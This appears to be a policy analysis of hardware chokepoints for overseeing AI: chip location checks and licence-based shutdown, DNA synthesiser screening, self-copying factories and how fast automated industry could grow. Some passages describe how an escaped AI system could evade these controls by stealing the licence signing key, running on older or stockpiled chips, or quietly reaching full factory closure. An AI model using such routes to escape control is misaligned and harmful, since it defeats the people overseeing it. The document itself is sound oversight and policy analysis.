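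Reports of undocumented parts are less certain. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American specialists who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries. Reuters cited anonymous sources, named no manufacturers and didn't know how many machines the specialists had examined. The US Department of Energy said that undisclosed functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know about them. That August, the Federal Highway Administration advised road authorities to check solar-powered roadside equipment for hidden radios. Public evidence doesn't show that anyone had used the radios to interfere with a grid.

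Lithuania acted before either report. A few days before the Deye shutdown, its parliament voted to bar companies from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The rule applied to new sites from May 2025 and to existing ones a year later. In September 2025 the Czech cyber-security agency warned operators of critical infrastructure about equipment managed from China. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that could exclude high-risk foreign suppliers from critical sectors, including electricity.

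Lithuania's threshold has the same weakness as thresholds for data centres. A 5-kilowatt household system is exempt, but one manufacturer with access to 600,000 of them could switch off 3 gigawatts when all were at full output. In a 2025 study for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV considered that enough to cause serious problems for Europe's grid.

Other governments have wanted remote control for themselves, which suggests that governments object to off-switches only when someone else decides who uses them. Since September 2020, South Australia has required owners of new rooftop solar systems to appoint an agent who can switch the panels off remotely. The grid operator first used this power in March 2021, when low demand threatened the grid's stability.

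### Benchtop DNA synthesisers

Biologists usually order custom DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies check whether an order matches a known dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to make both checks, and the group has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the market. A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA itself, without placing an order that a company could check.

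In a 2023 study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Sarah Carter, Jaime Yassif and Christopher Isaac recommended that manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesisers check who buys them, and that the machines screen each sequence before making it. The US health department's guidance of October 2023 asked manufacturers to restrict use to authorised people, keep records of what each machine makes and build in screening. British guidance followed in October 2024, and both countries' guidance was voluntary.

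In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy DNA and synthesisers only from companies that followed its screening rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The proposal to build screening into the machines therefore lost its main American incentive before the incentive had much chance to work.

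A company that screens orders can telephone the customer about a suspicious one and ask a biologist to examine the sequence, but a machine that does its own screening has to accept or refuse the order automatically, or refer it to somebody. The machine's list of dangerous sequences also needs regular updates. One reason to screen inside the machine is that drug companies don't want outsiders to see their designs. However, the non-profit SecureDNA offers an online service that checks encrypted sequences without learning what they are. Inspecting AI chips raises a similar conflict with trade secrets.

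### Units without the control

Existing laboratory machines and data-centre chips lack some of the proposed controls, though software can add some of these later. Nvidia's H100 chip has a protected area that could support location checks. But according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the Nvidia service it describes can cryptographically confirm the integrity only of the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An authority would also have to persuade owners to install the software.

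As more chips are built with the control, the older chips without it become a smaller share of the total. If the number of chips doubles every year and all new ones have the control, the older chips make up at most an eighth of the total after three years. This would help governments supervise the largest developers, who need new chips to keep up, more than it would help against an escaped AI system that could run on old ones.

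Manufacturers outside the scheme are a more lasting problem. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by selling satellites without American parts, which those rules didn't cover. He expects tracking requirements to drive chip buyers away too, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But American sales restrictions also pushed Chinese buyers towards Huawei, so the growth is weak evidence of how customers would react to a location check. Some buyers might even prefer tracked chips if being able to verify sales led the United States to approve more of them.

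Built-in controls depend on having few manufacturers, or on persuading all of them to take part. If small factories could one day make AI chips, their owners could leave the controls out.

### Tampering and shared flaws

A machine's owner often has the strongest reason to disable its controls, and can work on it in private. Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-funded groups and states, and doubts that any chip can resist a state completely. He recommends making tampering evident instead, as nuclear inspectors do with seals on equipment. If an owner had altered 5 per cent of the chips at a site, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. They would first need to know about the site, so this works much better for declared data centres than for hidden ones.

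Large numbers of chips can help the overseer if an owner has to alter each one by hand. If each chip took a skilled worker a day, 10,000 chips would take about 40 years of work. A state could hire enough workers to do that, but a small group probably couldn't. A flaw in the shared design is more dangerous, because an attacker who finds it may be able to use it on every chip. Researchers have repeatedly found such flaws in SGX, a security feature that Intel built into its processors to protect data even from the computer's owner.

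Makers can limit the damage from a break-in or stolen key by giving each chip its own key, keeping the means to repair its software, and giving the control as little power as possible. Somebody who broke into a location service could steal or falsify information about chips, but couldn't switch them off unless the service was connected to an off-switch. Somebody who stole the key that signs licences could authorise any chip, or perhaps block permits for everyone else. That would be particularly serious if the thief were an AI system, because the system would then control the main means of stopping it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the drafters of the Chip Security Act avoided requiring off-switches and prohibited features that would weaken cyber-security.

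### Power over all users

Licensing would give whoever held the signing key power over every user at once, including hospitals and foreign governments. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown, and a political rather than a technical one. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected hidden controls in its H20 chips. Nvidia says its GPUs contain no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Foreign customers would have less reason to buy GPUs that contained them.

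Petrie and other researchers suggest dividing the power to shut chips down, so that a licence would need approval from all or most of a group of governments. If all five members of a group had to approve each renewal, any one of them could stop the chips alone by refusing. If a single approval were enough, no government could abuse the system alone, but a dangerous developer would need only one friendly government. Requiring three approvals out of five would avoid both extremes. Alternatively, licences could renew automatically unless three governments objected, which would protect users from a deadlock but leave an AI system running while the governments argued. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this power.

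## Factories that could make most of their own parts

Customer lists, export bans and licences built into chips all work only if a project needs something from an outside maker. A factory that could copy itself from rock, scrap and sunlight would need no outside maker, and neither would its copies. Nobody is known to have built one. The closest attempts are a lunar factory that a NASA team designed in 1980 and a plastic 3D printer that still needed many parts from outside.

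A production system's closure is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. If a workshop can make everything except its motors, whoever controls the supply of motors can limit the number of workshops. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) applies the idea to energy and information as well as matter, so a factory that relies on people for instructions also lacks full closure. To copy itself, a factory has to make every kind of part it contains, in large enough numbers and fast enough.

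### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA design starts with a 100-ton "seed" that a rocket delivers to the Moon. Robots dig up soil, and the factory extracts chemical elements from it, turns them into parts and assembles the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells supplies the power. In a shorter account, Freitas and Zachary (1981) put the seed's diameter at 120 metres and its power use at 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. They assumed, as a trial value, that the seed would take one year to copy itself.

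The study's figure of 90 to 96 per cent closure comes from earlier work on space factories that didn't have to copy themselves. The missing 4 to 10 per cent consisted of "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

For its own factory, the team calculated closure by the mass of chemical elements. The calculation depends on how much soil the factory has to process for each kilogram of machinery. For an element n, this amount is

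R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the factory can recover, which the team set at 0.93. Iron makes up about 13 per cent of the soil in the lunar plains, so machinery that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so machinery that was just 1 per cent copper would need almost 750. The factory can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the hardest one to obtain determines the total.

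| Mix of elements in the machinery | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average American use of materials, simplified | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry in more detail | 84 | 2,984 kg |

With any of these mixes, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for 90 per cent closure. Reaching 100 per cent would take ten to a thousand times as much. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper.

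An overseer could more easily spot a factory that had reached full closure. A seed factory that made 100 tons of machinery a year from 18 elements would process 4,500 tons of soil a year, or about 12 tons a day, which fits in one lorry. If it used the 84 elements used in American industry, it would need about 800 tons a day. On Earth, a factory could use richer ores and process much less rock. But no single place has ores of all these metals, so the factory would need several mines or a supplier.

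Counting elements doesn't show that a factory can make the parts. A ball bearing is mostly iron, so it counts as almost fully closed even if the factory has no machine that can grind a ball accurately enough. The team handled this problem with a more general argument. Suppose the first design has P kinds of part, and making each kind requires machines that add k new kinds on average. Those new kinds need further machines, and so on, which gives a total of

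P × (1 + k + k² + …) = P / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If P is 1,000 and k is 0.5, the design ends up with 2,000 kinds of part. If k is 0.9 it ends up with 10,000, and if k is 1 or more the list never ends.

Freitas and Gilbreath are confident that a closed system can exist, because the world's industry already makes all the machines it uses. But they say the minimum size of such a system "remains unknown". It may not be very small, because Freitas and Zachary found that many parts of the factory couldn't be made much smaller without a new design. For example, one type of chemical plant it needed couldn't weigh much less than a ton.

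### The RepRap printer

RepRap is a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and colleagues at the University of Bath designed to print parts for more printers. It builds objects by squeezing out melted plastic in layers, and its designers published the plans for anyone to use. In May 2008, a RepRap built with parts printed by another RepRap printed its first component, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes.

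*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) gives the printer's closure as 48 per cent of its parts by number. That figure excludes nuts, bolts and washers, which people had to buy, and including them lowers it to 13 per cent. By mass, the second version of the printer made at most about a fifth of itself, since it weighed 7 kilograms and contained 1.1 litres of printed plastic. The RepRap project claims 70 per cent on its website but doesn't explain how it counted. Closure figures for this one kind of machine therefore range from 13 to 70 per cent, and none is comparable with NASA's.

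The printer's motors and electronics came from ordinary suppliers, and people assembled it using measuring tools that it couldn't make. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) projected that the printer could make 67 per cent of its parts, by number, with a different design, and 94 per cent if it could also print resin, flexible plastic and a metal that conducts electricity. He expected motors, cables, heating elements and some electronics to remain out of reach until the far future. These would be about 6 per cent of the parts, but the printer can't work without them.

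RepRap printers spread quickly despite their low closure. Jones and colleagues estimate that the number of RepRaps and related printers grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling about every three months, although they couldn't tell how many were copies. Growth was fast because anyone could buy the missing parts cheaply. A machine needs high closure only if someone is trying to withhold the parts it can't make.

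Most owners of 3D printers didn't want machines that could make most of their own parts either. Hackaday's *Getting It Right By Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that almost none of them printed other printers, because companies could mass-produce printers for less. Commercial competition will therefore do little to produce self-copying factories where parts are freely on sale. A group under embargo, or an AI system trying to avoid attention, might accept much higher costs.

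### What an overseer can do with the last few per cent

If a factory weighs M tonnes and has closure c, each copy needs (1 − c) × M tonnes of imports. With I tonnes of imports a year, the number of copies its owner can make each year is at most

n = I / ((1 − c) × M)

A 1,000-tonne factory with 95 per cent closure needs 50 tonnes of imports per copy, so 500 tonnes of imports a year allow ten copies. With 99 per cent closure, each copy needs 10 tonnes, so the same imports allow fifty copies, five times as many.

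Suppose an owner starts with one factory and every factory can copy itself once a year. The last column of this table assumes that nobody saves imports from one year for the next and that nothing wears out.

| Closure | Imports per copy | Most copies per year | Factories after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 tonnes | 10 | 76 |
| 99% | 10 tonnes | 50 | 264 |
| 100% | None | No limit | 1,024 |

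The import limit has no effect until the fifth year at 95 per cent closure, or the seventh at 99 per cent. After that, the owner can add only a fixed number of factories each year instead of doubling the total. Saving unused imports would raise the ten-year totals to 101 and 501, while wear would lower them. If the imported parts lasted five years, like AI chips, replacements would eventually use up all the imports, and the number of factories would level off at 50 or 250.

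If an overseer cuts off all imports, the factory could keep copying itself from a stockpile, because the last parts it imports are likely to be light and easy to store. Suppose it can make everything except its chips and a few other components, which together weigh one tonne per copy. A shipping container holding 25 tonnes would be enough for 25 copies. But rapid growth would soon use up the stockpile. Those 25 copies would bring the total to 26 factories, which is less than five doublings, and reaching 1,024 would take about 40 containers. If engineers cut the imports to 100 kilograms per copy, a single container would last for about eight doublings.

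Controlling chips would therefore do little to stop the first few copies of such a factory, but it could still prevent a thousand. An AI system that needed only enough industry to keep itself running could live off a stockpile of chips for years, but it would soon need a new source if it tried to outproduce human industry. It could try to build small chip factories, but those can't make AI chips yet.

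If factories could make all of their own parts (100 per cent closure), an overseer would have no imports to withhold. The factories would still need land, ore and energy, which are easier to see than chips in a container. An overseer could look for mines and large solar farms, but would have to send people to the site to shut a factory down.

### Estimates for an automated economy

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast industry could grow if machines did all the work. It describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving advice, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, including those who make robots. Finally, very small machines build things using nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough,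 and they expect whole sets of factories, rather than individual robots, to make copies of themselves.

Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One compares what American manufacturers produced in 2022, about $2.6 trillion, with the capital they used, about $5.4 trillion. (The note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in roughly two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because automated factories could run all night and AI systems might manage them better.

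The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace could do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But its makers would also have to build new factories, and building quickly costs more, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might then halve that time.

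An input-output analysis from 2026 uses much more detailed data. It combines tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others with figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. It adds industries that supply robots and computing in place of workers, then calculates the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

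An economy with only one product shows how the method works. Suppose making a dollar's worth of output uses up a dollars of materials, wears out d dollars of equipment, and requires b dollars of equipment to be in place. The amount left for expansion is 1 − a − d, so the growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) / b

If a is 0.50, d is 0.05 and b is 0.60, then g is 0.75 a year, and the economy doubles in about 11 months. The full calculation covers all the industries together and finds the mix in which they can all grow at the same highest rate. That mix has far more machinery and metal production, and far fewer services, than the present economy. The same project estimates that switching to it would take the United States several years.

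At "emergency" utilisation, roughly the rate at which manufacturers say they could run their plants in a national emergency, the growth rate in the analysis is 0.788 a year, which would double the economy in about ten and a half months. This estimate doesn't yet include the extra delay from construction at such a high growth rate.

Construction time matters more in a fast-growing economy, because steel tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing something else. The analysis therefore multiplies the capital cost of each product by about e^(g × T), where g is the growth rate and T is the average time before the product comes into use. For a building that takes a year, T is about six months, because materials arrive throughout the year. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, each dollar of construction then counts as about $1.34. A higher growth rate makes delays more costly, which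 in turn lowers the growth rate, so the analysis repeats the calculation until the growth rate it assumes matches the one it produces.

With six-month delays for buildings, one-month delays for equipment, and extra costs for poorer ores and renewable power, the growth rate falls to 0.59 a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years. If people also consume a plausible share of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years.

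These results are not separate confirmations of a one-year doubling time. NASA's team simply chose one year. Forethought credits its first method partly to Constantin Arnscheidt, who also did early work for the project behind the input-output analysis, and both methods start from US figures for capital and output.

Both estimates also model a whole economy, with its mines, steelworks and railways. A small factory working alone would have none of these unless it built or bought them, so it would probably grow more slowly. The estimates show how fast a country with fully automated industry might grow, and such a country would be easy to see. They are a much weaker guide to how fast a hidden factory might grow.

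### Would chipmaking be the slow sector?

A commenter on the input-output analysis suspected that advanced chip production would be the main limit on growth, because chip factories are extremely complex and take years to build. The analyst replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs. On the analyst's central estimate, a server with eight AI chips can replace more than a hundred workers. The analyst added that the economy can make up for slow construction by starting more chip factories earlier.

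The formula for delays partly supports this reply. If a chip factory takes four years to build, T is about two years, and at a growth rate of 0.59 each dollar spent on the factory counts as about $3.25. If chip factories were 2 per cent of all capital, the delay would increase the total capital the economy needed by only about 4.5 per cent.

But the builders would have to plan well ahead. The economy would grow about tenfold in four years, so chip factories would have to be sized for an economy ten times as large as the one in which work on them began. Money alone might not be enough, because ASML would have to make many more lithography machines and train people or AI systems to build them. The commenter suggested that chips might limit growth after the fourth doubling even if they didn't at the first. The analyst's results on the transition to rapid growth gave reason to doubt this, but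 the analyst hadn't investigated chipmaking in detail and admitted that the data might obscure such a limit by grouping chipmaking into a larger sector.

Chipmaking could also remain a chokepoint even if it didn't slow growth much, since chips would be just as hard to replace. Older kinds would be harder to control, because many more factories make them and they are probably good enough for most machine tools.

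### Reasons to doubt full closure

RepRap, a self-copying 3D printer, is far less precise than a factory would need to be to make its own robots and chips. It positions its nozzle to within 0.1 millimetres, and its smallest printed features are about 1.5 millimetres wide. Robot gears need precision of a few thousandths of a millimetre, and advanced chips need precision of nanometres. A copy can also be slightly less accurate than the original, and these errors could build up over generations. Jones and colleagues avoided this by letting people adjust each new printer with screws and digital callipers. A factory that made everything it needed would have to make its own measuring instruments too.

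Obtaining pure materials is another difficulty. RepRap can print with a plastic made from starch, but making the plastic requires drying an acid until less than one part in ten million is water. Jones and colleagues did this by passing dry nitrogen over the acid, so a closed factory using their method would need a source of dry nitrogen. Thousands of ordinary materials have similar requirements, and each may add equipment that needs further materials. These additions push k towards 1 in the formula for parts.

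The most serious problem for small factories may be the number of separate processes they would need. American industry is closed, or nearly so, partly because it is large enough to keep a specialised machine busy making one kind of valve. A 1,000-tonne factory would need general-purpose machines to make many kinds of part, and such machines tend to be slower and less precise. It could simplify its design, as the NASA team did by using 18 elements, but simpler machines may perform worse. Jones and colleagues concluded that nobody had built a machine that copied itself from raw materials unaided, and that proposals for one were extremely vague about the engineering.

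None of this proves full closure is impossible. Large industries achieve it, and AI systems might find simpler designs that human engineers have had little reason to look for. Closure could also rise gradually. In a later model of lunar industry, rockets land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment in total over about 20 years. People operate the machines remotely at first, and the industry develops in stages towards full closure. But no experiment has shown how small a closed factory could be, or how long it would take to copy itself.

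### How much warning an overseer would have

The time an overseer has to act depends on how quickly the number of factories doubles and how early the overseer notices. Suppose an overseer notices a project once it has ten factories and can no longer contain it once it has 1,000. That is a hundredfold increase, so the overseer has about 6.6 doubling times to act.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Time to respond |
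|---|---|---|
| The most recent doubling of the world's robots | 6 years | 40 years |
| Input-output analysis, with consumption | 2.2 years | 15 years |
| Input-output analysis, all output reinvested | 1.2 years | 8 years |
| Forethought's early robot factories | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| Forethought's comparison with rats | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| Forethought's comparison with fruit flies | A few days (here 3) | 3 weeks |

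The bottom two rows are upper limits on speed. Forethought bases them on how fast animals with brains can multiply, which is weak evidence about factories. But it also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Starting from a one-year doubling time, the hundredfold increase would then take between two and about six years. Most of that time would pass before the number of factories looked alarming. For example, if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, going from ten factories to 80 would take three years, and from 80 to 1,000 less than two.

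On the sceptical view, an overseer keeps a chokepoint for as long as some necessary part remains too hard for the factory to make. This could be decades, but the end of that period might be difficult to notice. A factory that can make 99 per cent of its own parts looks much like one that can make all of them, and the clearest outward difference is that the second has stopped buying parts. An overseer who relied on sales records could mistake this for a failed project.

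People who do a necessary job provide a separate warning, because they can report what they see or stop working. In Forethought's first stage, people still do most of the physical work, so an AI system couldn't expand its industry without them. RepRap needed people to assemble it. The NASA team thought that a lunar factory might still need a few people to handle unexpected faults, and that removing people entirely from industry on Earth was highly unlikely in the near term. In 1980, the Japanese company Fanuc was already planning a plant where robots would make robots, with about 100 staff to supervise them.

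By definition, an economy with fully autonomous factories needs no human physical labor. Today every stage of production needs people, and Cotra guesses that the total is in the tens of millions. That number should fall a long way before any factory reaches full closure, and a government could track it by requiring mines, parts makers and chip factories to report which steps they can run without staff.
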